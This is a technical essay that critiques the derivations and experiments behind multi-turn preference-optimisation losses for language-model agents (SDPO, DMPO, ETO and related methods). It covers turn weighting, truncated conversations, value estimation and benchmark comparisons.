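Ma and colleagues say SDPO rests on a "rigorous theoretical framework". The cancellation of $Z$ is exact, but the closed form it starts from omits the Bellman flow constraint, and the steps before and after the cancellation also have problems.

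### The weights that the derivation implies

To get from the difference above to the published loss, Ma and colleagues substitute their formula for the occupancy measure. They don't show this step, but it is a short calculation. Each occupancy log-ratio is a running total of ordinary log-ratios, and adding these totals up over the segment gives

$$\sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)}=n\sum_{k=0}^{e-1}\ell_k+n\,\ell_e+(n-1)\,\ell_{e+1}+\dots+\ell_{e+n-1}.$$

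The sum over $k$ covers the shared prefix and has the factor $n$ on both sides, so it cancels. The turns of the segment keep the weights $n, n-1, \dots, 1$. The derivation therefore gives weights of 2 and 1 to the typical SDPO segment, which has two of the agent's turns, and 3, 2 and 1 to a segment with three. The published loss gives each turn a weight of 1.

Ma and colleagues' printed occupancy formula stops one turn too early, like the one in the DMPO paper. Taken literally, it would give weights of 2, 1 and 0, and a single-turn segment would have no weight. They can't intend this, since they treat segments of length one as ordinary DPO.

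The weights matter most for the first turn, which GPT-4o identified as the error. Suppose $\beta=1$, the two segments differ only in this turn, the reference policy gives both versions equal probability, and the better version has a reward 1 higher. With a weight of 3, the log-ratios need to differ by only one third to fit the preferences, so the better version gets a probability of 58%. With a weight of 1, they must differ by 1, and the probability is 73%.

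If the replies are deterministic and both conversations end with the segment, 73% is the correct answer under the policy penalty. The published loss is therefore better than its derivation. Equal weights follow from the backward solution, but that solution requires both sides to run to a real end, and most SDPO segments do not meet this condition.

### Unfinished conversations

By Ma and colleagues' counts, the cut removed at least one exchange from 845 of the 1,019 pairs (83%), but the percentages printed beside the counts imply 93%. The paper doesn't specify which of the two conversations the figures describe.

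A cut leaves the soft value of the last state in the equation, just as an artificial turn limit does. Let $c = e+n$ be the first turn after the cut. With deterministic replies inside the segments, the backward solution gives

$$\sum_{t=e}^{c-1}\big(r_t^w-r_t^l\big)=\beta\sum_{t=e}^{c-1}\big(\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l\big)-\big(V(s_c^w)-V(s_c^l)\big).$$

Equal lengths don't make the two end values equal, because the conversations are in different states by then.

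Suppose an assistant sells blankets. In the chosen conversation, it spends two turns finding out what the customer needs and describing a blanket that fits. In the rejected one, it spends two turns listing discounts. Both segments end just before the customer decides whether to buy. The probability of a purchase is 0.8 in the first conversation and 0.2 in the second. A purchase earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns any reward.

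Neither segment contains any reward, and all the benefit of the good opening comes after the cut. The preference model in SDPO's derivation adds up the rewards in each segment, so it scores the two equally. A judge who followed it would choose at random, and the model would learn nothing from the loss. Yet the end values are 0.8 and 0.2, so under the optimal policy $\beta$ times the summed log-ratios should differ by 0.6.

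The same difficulty arises outside language models. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two segments of a car driving near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped, which lowers its reward. Summed reward favours the car that is about to crash. The paper proposes a model based on regret, which takes the value of the end state into account. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) adds an estimate of the final value to each segment's score, whereas SDPO has no such term.

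The cut is often harmless, though. In the camping example, it removes little more than thanks and a promise to talk later, and two end states have equal values when there is nothing left to gain from either. Ma and colleagues counted 645 of 1,019 pairs that lost at most two messages. The problem is likely to be worse in negotiations or shopping tasks, where the result can depend on the last few turns.

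### One label for a whole conversation

SDPO's labels are better than its preference model suggests, because they come from whole conversations. In the sales example, a purchase after the cut still raises the chosen side's score, so the label carries information about the later payoff. But the loss attributes the result of the whole conversation to the turns in the segment.

Let $G$ be the reward that a conversation actually earned after the cut. Adding it to both sides of the previous equation gives the difference between the two total scores:

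$$\beta\sum_{t=e}^{c-1}\big(\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l\big)+\big(G^w-V(s_c^w)\big)-\big(G^l-V(s_c^l)\big).$$

The loss omits everything after the first sum. For each conversation, the omitted part is the reward earned after the cut minus the value of the state at the cut. If the remaining replies are deterministic and the conversations really end, this difference is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the discarded log-ratios.

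Suppose the first customer in the sales example buys and the second does not. The total scores differ by 1, so the loss fits a difference of 1 where 0.6 would be correct. The first result is 0.2 above its expected value and the second is 0.2 below, which accounts for the extra 0.4. If developers collected such pairs regardless of the result, a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the good opening 64% of the time, and the fitted difference would be 0.57. Labels for whole conversations can therefore nearly replace the missing end values if the conversations are not selected by score. SDPO does select them by score, so the bias toward lucky replies remains.

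In the blanket pair, the discarded turns contain the real mistake. The two conversations differ by 1 in total score, and the loss attributes the whole difference to one choice, whether to buy the wool blanket or return to the results. With $\beta=1$, the fitted policy buys immediately 73% of the time, while the optimal policy does so 59% of the time. At $s_5$, where the agent chose cotton, the fitted policy still picks wool 50% of the time instead of the optimal 73%, because that turn is not in the loss.

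The fitted policy gets the right blanket in 87% of conversations and the optimal policy does in 89%, so the damage is small in this shop. But the agent has learned to avoid browsing when it should have learned to check the material, which would hurt its performance on a task where the first result is wrong. If GPT-4o had located the error at the cotton purchase instead, the agent would have branched there, each side would have had one final turn, and the loss would have been exact. SDPO therefore depends heavily on locating the error accurately in this first step.

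Training also lowers the probability of any correct turns inside the rejected segment. If only one of the agent's five turns is bad, training on the whole conversation makes the four good turns less likely. A typical SDPO segment contains the erroneous turn and the one after it, so training on it makes at most one good turn less likely. This improvement supports the claim of less noise.

However, SDPO can still make an important turn less likely. Suppose the agent insults its partner and then apologizes. The apology is a good response to a bad situation, but it falls inside the rejected segment, so SDPO makes it less likely. The chosen segment can't offset this, because it never reaches the state after the insult. If the apology comes after the cut, the model learns nothing about it from this pair. Similarly, when the segments end before the turns that close a deal, the agent closes deals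 only as well as it learned to by imitation.

Ma and colleagues concede that rejected segments may include irrelevant or error-free turns and may miss some errors, and that more control over which turns to select would help. But their derivation requires segments of equal length, and they say they know of no theory that supports unequal ones.

For deterministic replies, the backward solution gives one, as long as both segments run to the real end of the conversation or the loss includes the two end values. Cutting the blanket pair to equal lengths removes a constant that this theory doesn't contain and introduces an end value of 0.62.

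### GPT-4o's influence on the pairs

GPT-4o scores the conversations, locates the error, chooses the segment, and plays the partner in some of the training conversations. If it misjudges what makes a conversation succeed, the mistake can affect every stage. For example, if it overrates friendly wording, friendly conversations will score higher, unfriendly messages will look like errors, and the selected segments will contain the friendliest passages. The instructions somewhat encourage this by allowing GPT-4o to pick a message as the error because it could have been warmer.

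The prompts also require GPT-4o to find something. When it looks for the error, it must name one of the agent's messages, even if the agent did nothing wrong. When it chooses the segment, the prompt labels one conversation as better, and GPT-4o must pick the part that caused the improvement. If the higher score was due to a lucky reply from the partner, GPT-4o still has to pick some of the agent's turns as the cause.

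GPT-4o also chooses only where the segment ends, because the start is fixed at the erroneous turn. In 89% of pairs, it ends the segment after the agent's next message. That may often be the right place, but a model that habitually picks short passages would produce the same pattern. The authors' check of 40 pairs cannot separate these explanations, because they rated whether each choice was reasonable, not whether the selected turns caused the higher score. To test this, one could keep the selected turns, let the agent finish the conversation several times from the cut, and compare the average score with that of continuations from the rejected segment. This would also estimate the two missing end values.

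## Can the leftover terms be estimated or modelled instead of removed?

Dividing by length and cutting to equal length both discard information to remove a constant. Developers could instead extend the shorter conversation, change the assumption about what judges compare, or estimate the missing values.

### Padding the shorter conversation

In a footnote, Xiong and colleagues suggest treating a conversation that has reached its final answer as being in an absorbing state, like the ended state used earlier for the occupancy penalty. The conversation stays there until a fixed number of turns has passed, so all conversations formally have the same length.

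In the value formulation, padding adds only zeros. Waiting is the only possible action in the ended state, so every policy gives it a probability of 1 and its log-ratio is zero. The reward is zero, and so is the soft value, $\beta \log(1 \cdot e^0)$. Padding the chosen blanket conversation from three turns to six doesn't change the sum of its log-ratios. Padding therefore serves only to extend a proof for a fixed number of turns to conversations of different lengths.

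Padding affects DMPO's closed form, which adds $\beta \log Z$ at every turn, including the padded ones. With an infinite horizon, these terms sum to $\beta \log Z/(1-\gamma)$ on each side, so they cancel for any $Z$. Turn $t$ then has weight $\gamma^t$, as in the occupancy penalty, apart from a constant factor that only rescales $\beta$.

This weight doesn't depend on the length of the conversation, so the shared turns cancel too. In the blanket pair, opening the first result has a weight of 0.9 on both sides, whereas DMPO gives it 0.63 on one and 0.79 on the other. A finite common horizon also makes these terms cancel, but the weights then depend on an arbitrary choice of horizon. The wool purchase has a weight of 0.59 with a horizon of six turns and 0.71 with ten.

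For padded conversations, the infinite sum in the loss of Nika and colleagues reduces to the recorded turns:

$$\beta\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)}=\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\ell_t.$$

This works only if the ended state keeps the conversation's history. If all finished conversations shared one ended state, its occupancy ratio would depend on how often and how early each policy finishes. Conversations of different lengths enter that state at different times, so a length-dependent term would return, and the recorded pair would not be enough to calculate it.

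Padding assumes that turns after the end of a conversation have zero reward. If each padded turn had reward $c$, the effect would be the same as subtracting $c$ from the reward of every real turn. Padding can therefore separate DMPO's constant from a judge's dislike of extra turns, which division by length does not distinguish. The constant cancels because it applies to padded turns as well, while the dislike remains because it applies only to real turns.

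The assumption is wrong for a run that stopped at a limit used only during data collection, because its end value is not zero.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

So far, the judge has compared total rewards. Knox and colleagues call this the partial return model when it is applied to segments. They propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one:

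$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad p(\tau^w\succ\tau^l)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau^l)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau^w)\big).$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the best expected future rewards without a KL penalty. Regret is zero for the best action in a state and positive for any worse action. An action's advantage is the negative of its regret.

In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1, so two segments of two steps both have a total reward of −2. One segment contains only the best steps and the other only bad ones. The partial return model predicts no preference between them, while the regret model predicts a preference for the segment with the best steps.

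Comparing segments of equal length also hides the penalty for taking longer. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step never changes such a comparison, but it can change the best policy. For example, an agent should finish quickly if it loses 1 per step, but never finish if it gains 1 per step. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on partial return may not identify the right reward function when trajectories from a state can have different lengths. SDPO's equal cut has this drawback because it removes evidence about the penalty for extra turns along with the constant.

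With deterministic replies, the intermediate values cancel and the regret becomes

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\sum_t r_t-V^*(s_{\text{end}}).$$

If both conversations also start in the same state and really end, the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward, so the two models give the same preferences whatever the lengths. In the blanket pair, returning to the results has no regret, because the agent can still buy the wool blanket later. Buying the cotton blanket has a regret of 1, so the two sides have total regrets of 0 and 1. Extra harmless turns would not change these totals.

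The regret model is more useful when these conditions fail. If the advantages include the KL penalty, the backward solution makes each advantage equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio. A judge who compares them prefers the chosen side with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\ell_t^w-\beta\sum_t\ell_t^l\Big).$$

This is exactly the probability in the plain ETO loss, with no leftover terms, even if replies are random, segments stop early or lengths differ. In the earlier sales assistant example, this judge would rate the plain offer 0.1 above the gamble whether or not the customer reacted well, so keeping the luckiest of five conversations would not mislead the model.

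But this requires a judge who ignores results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. They suggest using the deterministic formula for judges who look at outcomes, even when transitions are random. That formula includes the end values but doesn't correct for luck, so the reply surprises would remain in the loss.

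They found that regret predicted human preferences better than partial return, but they tested this in a grid world with deterministic transitions, so luck played no part. The regret model also assumes that judges recognize the best decision, and it does not describe a program that checks only the final answer.

### Learning directly from advantages

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn the regret model into a training loss. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. For the optimal policy in this setting, $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $A^*$ is the advantage and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An advantage already has the value of its state subtracted, so no unknown normalizer appears. The loss is

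$$L_{\mathrm{CPL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\Big).$$

Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty changes the log-probabilities to log-ratios. Hejna and colleagues describe this version as a multi-step generalization of DPO. Without discounting, it is the same as the ETO loss but is derived from a different assumption about the judge.

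The method is defined for segments of equal length $k$, and its convergence proof relies on this. The proof removes one action at a time from the end of each segment, which is possible because the exponentials of $A^*/\alpha$ sum to one in every state. As printed, this step works only without discounting, since the exponentials of discounted advantages do not sum to one.

A simpler argument avoids the problem. If two segments differ only in their last action, a perfect fit determines the difference between those two actions' advantages. The requirement that probabilities sum to one then determines the advantages themselves. Adding pairs of unequal length to the data would not invalidate this argument, so the theory doesn't require equal lengths.

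But unequal lengths do affect what the sum measures. The log-probability of a discrete action is never positive, so in the original loss an extra turn can lower a segment's score but never raise it. If each turn has four equally good wordings, each with a probability of 0.25, three turns lower the score by $4.16\,\alpha$ even if they contain no mistakes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the model predicts that a judge would prefer an otherwise equal segment without these turns 60% of the time.

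A reference policy that also gives each wording a probability of 0.25 makes all three log-ratios zero. The KL version therefore has no automatic penalty for length, but it still sums the penalties for mistakes. In the blanket shop, the reference policy's final choice between cotton and wool adds −0.12 to the score on average. A long segment with several small mistakes can score below a short one with a single larger mistake. That ranking would be wrong if the judge cares about the average quality of the turns.

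Hejna and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated robot-arm tasks with segments of 64 steps. They calculated the preferences from estimated regret, so these tests show how well the loss works when its assumption about the judge is true.

With 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset, the results were mixed. On one hopping-robot dataset, the method scored 109.1 and Preference Transformer, which first learns a reward model, scored 86.7. On one walking-robot dataset, the method scored 48.3 and Preference Transformer scored 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking-robot labels may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. They mention multi-turn dialogue only as a future application.

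### A judge who expects the current policy to continue

The regret model requires judges to know how a perfect agent would continue. In SP3O, Assmus and colleagues assume only that they can guess how the agent they are watching would continue. The score of a segment with $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_L,a_L).$$

$\hat Q^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the judge's estimate of the future reward if the reference policy continues from the last step. This places the model between partial return and regret.

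SDPO cuts the blanket pair to one turn on each side, which gives four different answers. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and no discounting.

| What the judge compares | Wool purchase | Return to the results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the segment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward plus the reference policy's future reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantages with the KL penalty | 0.172 | −0.208 | 0.380 |
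| Advantages without the penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loss on log-ratios leads to the optimal policy, which buys immediately 59% of the time, only if the difference is 0.380. SP3O's preference model would give 62%, much closer than the 73% from partial return. The ordinary regret model would give 50%, because a perfect agent loses nothing by browsing. So the derivation from regret needs a judge whose advantages include the KL penalty, which is strange to expect of a person. Hejna and colleagues suggest this might hold for people who have seen only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine much beyond them.

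SP3O collects several judgements of each pair and converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in score. It uses this difference in a policy-gradient update instead of a loss on log-ratios, and the update also works with random transitions. In the robot experiments, the simulated judge gave 50 judgements per pair.

The choice of segment length involves a trade-off. If the judge's estimate of future reward can be wrong by up to $\nu$, and the segments contain $N$ steps altogether, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

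$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Longer segments reduce the weight of the judge's guess but leave fewer segments to average over. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $N = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 1$, the bound is 1.19 for one step, 0.97 for 14 steps and 1.36 for 50 steps. Without discounting, the second term would not shrink at all, so a longer segment would help with the judge's error only if it reached the real end.

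Assmus and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated running robot, where the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judge could see.

SP3O doesn't avoid the problem of unequal lengths, since its theory assumes that both segments have $L$ steps. In the robot tests, the judge's estimate came from the rest of the recorded run, and when one run had fewer steps left than the other, both estimates covered only that smaller number of steps. When training a language model to write less toxic text, Assmus and colleagues used sentences of different lengths as segments, so they averaged the log-probabilities. The judge there compared the toxicity of the sentences without estimating any future value, so this test provides little evidence about the preference model.

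### Estimating values from extra conversations

If judges do compare total rewards, developers can keep that assumption and add the missing terms to the loss as a margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\ell_t^w-\beta\sum_t\ell_t^l+m\Big),\qquad m=\Big(\sum_t\delta_t^w-\sum_t\delta_t^l\Big)-\Big(V(s_{\text{end}}^w)-V(s_{\text{end}}^l)\Big).$$

The value network that Xiong and colleagues propose would supply the reply surprises in this margin. They acknowledge that it makes the distinction between direct preference learning and classical deep reinforcement learning less clear.

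Rollouts, which are extra conversations continued from a recorded state, can estimate end values without an extra network. In the earlier example of two sales conversations cut just before the customer decides, the end values are 0.8 and 0.2. With eight rollouts from each cut, the estimated difference of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.2. Doing this for all 1,019 of SDPO's pairs would take 16,304 partial conversations. Rollouts also require a simulator that can restart from the middle of a conversation, which is impossible with a live customer.

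An average of rollout rewards estimates the value of the policy that produced them, but the loss requires the soft value of the optimal policy. For deterministic replies, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the soft value as an exponential average over the reference policy's rollouts, but an estimate from a few rollouts can be very unreliable when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 5% of the time, success is worth 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The true soft value is 0.70. With 16 rollouts, the estimate is 0.72 if exactly one succeeds, but there is a 44% chance that none does, which gives an estimate of 0.

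Rollouts from the branch point can remove both the surprises and the end values. Developers would sample several continuations after each competing turn and average the results. The difference between the two averages estimates $Q(s_b,a^w)-Q(s_b,a^l)$, which under the optimal policy equals $\beta$ times the difference between the two turns' log-ratios. Only one turn per side enters the loss, so the lengths of the continuations don't matter. The remaining error comes from sampling and from rolling out an imperfect policy.

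This need not take more computation than choosing the best conversation. In the sales assistant example, the average of the five gambles is correct in expectation, unlike the best of them, and it ranks the two openings correctly 81% of the time. But each set of rollouts trains only one decision, whereas a whole conversation trains every turn.

Xiong and colleagues describe two ways of using rollouts to score an intermediate step in a mathematics problem. One uses the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the other checks whether at least one does. The second method has the same weakness as keeping the best conversation. If one step leads to success 20% of the time and another 60%, the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts is 83% for the first step and 99.9% for the second, so most of the difference disappears.

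### Values implied by the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, obtain values from the policy's own log-ratios. They treat each token as an action, so transitions are deterministic. Their value is the expected reward without the KL penalty, which adds a correction to the usual identity. Without discounting, it reads

$$V(s_{t+1})=V(s_t)+\beta\,\ell_t-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)-r_t,$$

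where $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ is the divergence between the trained and reference policies in that state. Starting from an estimate of the first value, the method applies this formula until the end of the answer. No reward remains there, so the final value should be zero, and the loss penalizes its square. When the only reward is a final $R$, this loss is

$$\frac12\left[\sum_t\big(\beta\,\ell_t-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)\big)-(R-\bar R)\right]^2.$$

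The starting value is $\bar R$, the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

In the blanket shop with $\beta = 1$, the branch point has a value of 0.884 under this definition. Along the rejected conversation, the value falls to 0.731 when the agent returns to the results, stays there for two forced clicks, and reaches zero when it buys cotton. The single purchase on the chosen side also brings the value to zero. The method handles each run separately, so no normalizer has to cancel between runs of different lengths. The resulting policy buys immediately 57% of the time instead of 59%, because each decision ignores the KL penalty on later turns.

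The group average introduces sampling error. With eight answers and a 50% success rate, the standard error of the starting value is 0.18. This error is the same for every answer in the group, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

Kang and colleagues report better results on four mathematics benchmarks than GRPO, a common method that gives every token in an answer the same credit. They trained on single answers, and their derivation doesn't cover random replies. Random replies should only add noise to the squared loss on fresh runs that nobody has selected by result, because the reply surprises average zero.

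The implied values can't supply the end values that SDPO lacks. A value carried forward to the cut contains the same log-ratios that training is meant to fit, so subtracting it would cancel them. Only the recorded rewards would remain inside the sigmoid, and the model would learn nothing. Working backwards from the real end avoids this problem, but it needs the turns that the cut removed, and putting them back restores the loss for the whole conversation.

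## Do the experiments show that the leftover normalizer harms training?

The published experiments do not show that the leftover normalizer harms training. DMPO usually scores slightly higher than plain DPO, and SDPO training can fail completely when rejected segments are longer than chosen ones. But the leftover normalizer does not predict either pattern well, and the way each loss weights the turns explains both at least as well.

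### DMPO against plain DPO

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the three simulated environments that Song and colleagues had used for ETO. WebShop has 200 test tasks. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld each have a "seen" test set, with the kinds of tasks found in training, and an "unseen" one with new variations. Scores are average rewards between 0 and 1. ALFWorld gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, while the other two also reward partial success.

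The experiments used two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. As in ETO, each pair consisted of an expert run and the imitation-trained model's own run on the same task. Some of the model's runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The "noisy" setting used these runs as the rejected side, and the "clean" setting used the rest.

These are the results for noisy pairs, averaged over three random seeds:

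| Test set | Llama-2, DPO | Llama-2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher than plain DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average lead is only 0.006. The largest difference is in plain DPO's favour, on ALFWorld's seen tasks with Llama-2. Even that difference could be due to chance, because with 140 tasks and a success rate near 45%, a score has a standard error of about 0.04. The spread between seeds does not include this error.

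Llama-2 gained most from DMPO in WebShop and lost in ALFWorld. If every extra turn left a harmful constant behind, DMPO should have helped most in ALFWorld, where the length gap between failed and expert runs should be much larger than in WebShop. An expert run in ALFWorld takes 10.1 turns on average, while failed runs continue to the step limit, which is typically 40 according to Zhao and colleagues, so the gap should be about 30 turns. In WebShop, experts need 4.9 turns and the usual limit is 10, so the gap is about five turns at most.

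By a rough calculation, the effect in ALFWorld should be large enough to see easily in the scores. Suppose the reference policy succeeds after 10 turns 60% of the time and fails after 40 turns the rest of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Song and colleagues chose for ALFWorld, and no discounting, DMPO's closed form gives a residual of −2.4 for a pair whose rewards differ by only 1.

In ALFWorld, training on the noisy pairs probably made Llama-2 worse under either loss. Song and colleagues' imitation-only agent, which has the same base model, scored 0.600 on seen tasks and 0.672 on unseen ones, well above both agents trained on those pairs. The comparison is not exact, because the imitation-only agent came from a separate training run.

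Shi and colleagues report results for clean pairs only for Llama-2, in WebShop and ScienceWorld. The last row gives the scores Song and colleagues had published for their ETO agent.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO, run by Shi and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
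| ETO, run by Song and colleagues | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

DMPO's WebShop lead of 0.003 equals 0.6 of a perfect purchase over all 200 tasks. Its only sizeable lead is on ScienceWorld's seen tasks, where it beats the rerun of ETO by 0.039. But the original ETO agent beats the rerun by 0.053 on the same tasks, and it beats DMPO on both ScienceWorld test sets. Training details therefore matter at least as much as the change of loss.

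Tuning may also have favoured DMPO. Shi and colleagues searched nine values of $\beta$ and ten of $\gamma$, which allows up to 90 combinations, while plain DPO has no $\gamma$ to adjust. They don't mention separate validation tasks. If they chose settings by test score, DMPO would have had more chances to score well by luck.

They also compared the trained models on MT-Bench, whose 80 two-part chat questions are unrelated to the agents' tasks. After ALFWorld training, DMPO won 23.8% of the second parts, lost 6.2%, and tied the rest. DMPO thus appears to preserve general chat ability better. Its lower weights on later turns make each update weaker, which could explain this result whether or not a normalizer is involved.

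### Long runs and late noise

To test the effect of length more directly, Shi and colleagues divided the noisy ScienceWorld pairs into three equal-sized groups by the length of the rejected run, then trained Mistral on each group. Plain DPO's score fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed much steadier. They attribute this to length normalization.

However, the groups differ in more than length. A longer noisy run can contain more repeated actions and nonsense. It may also come from a harder task, for which the expert's run is longer too, so the group with the longest rejected runs may not have the largest length gaps. The losses also differ in more than one way, because DMPO both divides by length and discounts later turns. Shi and colleagues attribute their results for noisy pairs to DMPO's emphasis on early expert turns and its low weight on late, noisy ones.

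Their test of different values of $\gamma$ supports this explanation. In WebShop, both base models did best with a smaller $\gamma$ on noisy pairs and a larger one on clean pairs. A small $\gamma$ suppresses late turns, but it also leaves little of the normalizer for length normalization to remove. If the chosen run has five turns and the rejected one ten, discounting without length normalization leaves 4.7 unmatched copies of $\beta \log Z$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, 2.4 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and only 0.06 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

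In WebShop, Llama-2's gain from DMPO was therefore larger where normalization matters less. It gained 0.025 over plain DPO on noisy pairs, where a small $\gamma$ works better, and 0.003 over ETO on clean pairs, where a large one does. The comparison is imperfect because removing repetitive runs probably also removes some of the longest ones, so the clean pairs may have smaller length gaps and a smaller constant to remove.

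DMPO also changes how strongly training pushes down the rejected side as a whole. With a chosen run of 10 turns and a rejected run of 40, plain DPO counts four times as many log-ratios on the rejected side. At $\gamma = 0.5$, DMPO's weights add up to 1.99 on the chosen side and 2.00 on the rejected side, so the imbalance almost disappears. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are 4.6 and 9.4.

The steadier scores could therefore come from removing the constant, ignoring late noise or balancing the two sides. Comparing DMPO with a loss that discounts turns without dividing by length would help distinguish these causes. At a large $\gamma$, that loss would leave the constant in place, so if DMPO clearly outperformed it, the result would be evidence for normalization. Shi and colleagues compared DMPO only with losses that neither discount turns nor divide by length.

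### The same conversations under two losses

Ma and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their test set has 90 SOTOPIA scenarios with five pairs of characters each. The agent talks to a copy of itself, to GPT-4o and to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scores how well the agent reached its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship fared, from −5 to 5.

The Llama-3.1-8B columns below give the average of all six scores, for the full test set and for a subset of hard scenarios. The paper tests Mistral with only two of the partners, so the last column gives the average of four scores. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns.

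| Method | Llama, all scenarios | Llama, hard scenarios | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.16 | 3.86 | 5.32 |
| DPO on one turn | 5.34 | 4.23 | 5.49 |
| ETO | 5.45 | 4.20 | 5.61 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 4.11 | 5.63 |
| SDPO | 5.63 | 4.44 | 5.79 |

ETO and DMPO trained on the same pairs of whole conversations, so only the loss differs. Their scores are almost equal. ETO is ahead by 0.02 with Llama, and DMPO is ahead by about the same amount with Mistral. If leftover constants did serious damage in these pairs, DMPO should have a clear lead. The result would be stronger if Ma and colleagues had reported which $\gamma$ they used and how much the lengths differ in these pairs. If most of the paired conversations have similar lengths, DMPO has little to correct.

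SDPO's lead of 0.18 is harder to interpret because its data are different. It starts from the same failed conversations as ETO, but its lead could come from the branching, the choice of turns or the equal lengths. The quality of SDPO's winning conversations alone does not explain the lead, since the Llama agent scored 5.17, about the same as before, when Ma and colleagues simply trained it to imitate those conversations.

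On the hard scenarios, single-turn DPO beats both ETO and DMPO. Each of its pairs compares two messages written after the same history, so the normalizer cancels exactly. But it scores lower than both on the full test set, where the theory would predict the same advantage.

Small differences in these tables may be noise. Both speakers sample their words at random, but Ma and colleagues tested each agent only once because they found that the scores remained stable. If the standard deviation of goal scores across tasks is 2 points, the average over the 450 conversations in which the agent talks to itself has a standard error of 0.09.

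GPT-4o also scores the test after helping to build SDPO's training data, so SDPO may partly train the agent to produce text that GPT-4o scores highly. For example, all the preference-trained agents write more than the imitation-only agent, and GPT-4o may give longer text higher scores. Ma and colleagues checked this by ending conversations after ten of the SDPO agent's turns, which made the amount of text similar. SDPO still scored higher than the other multi-turn methods.

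### When segments have unequal lengths

The most relevant experiment varies the lengths of the two segments. The first two columns of the table give the number of "turns" in each segment. Segments of one, three and five "turns" appear to contain one, two and three agent turns, respectively.

| Rejected segment | Chosen segment | Goal, self-chat | Relationship, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, with GPT-4o |
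|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | none | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 | 8.10 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 | 8.09 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o's choice | same length | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 3.08 | 7.68 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 7.91 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
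| all after the error | all after the error | 8.19 | 3.34 | 7.97 | 3.01 |

Equal segments of three or more turns did best. When the chosen segment was longer, training worked but scores were lower. When the rejected segment was longer, the agent could no longer hold a normal conversation. Ma and colleagues conclude that unequal lengths harm training because $Z$ doesn't cancel. They add that the damage shrinks as the lengths become more similar, which would explain why ETO works without any control over length.

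The last row uses the same branched conversations as SDPO but keeps all their turns after the error. It scores slightly below ETO's 8.29 in self-chat, and ETO samples its winning conversations from scratch, so branching alone brought no visible benefit. SDPO's advantage must therefore come largely from the cut. But besides making the lengths equal, the cut changes which turns the agent learns from.

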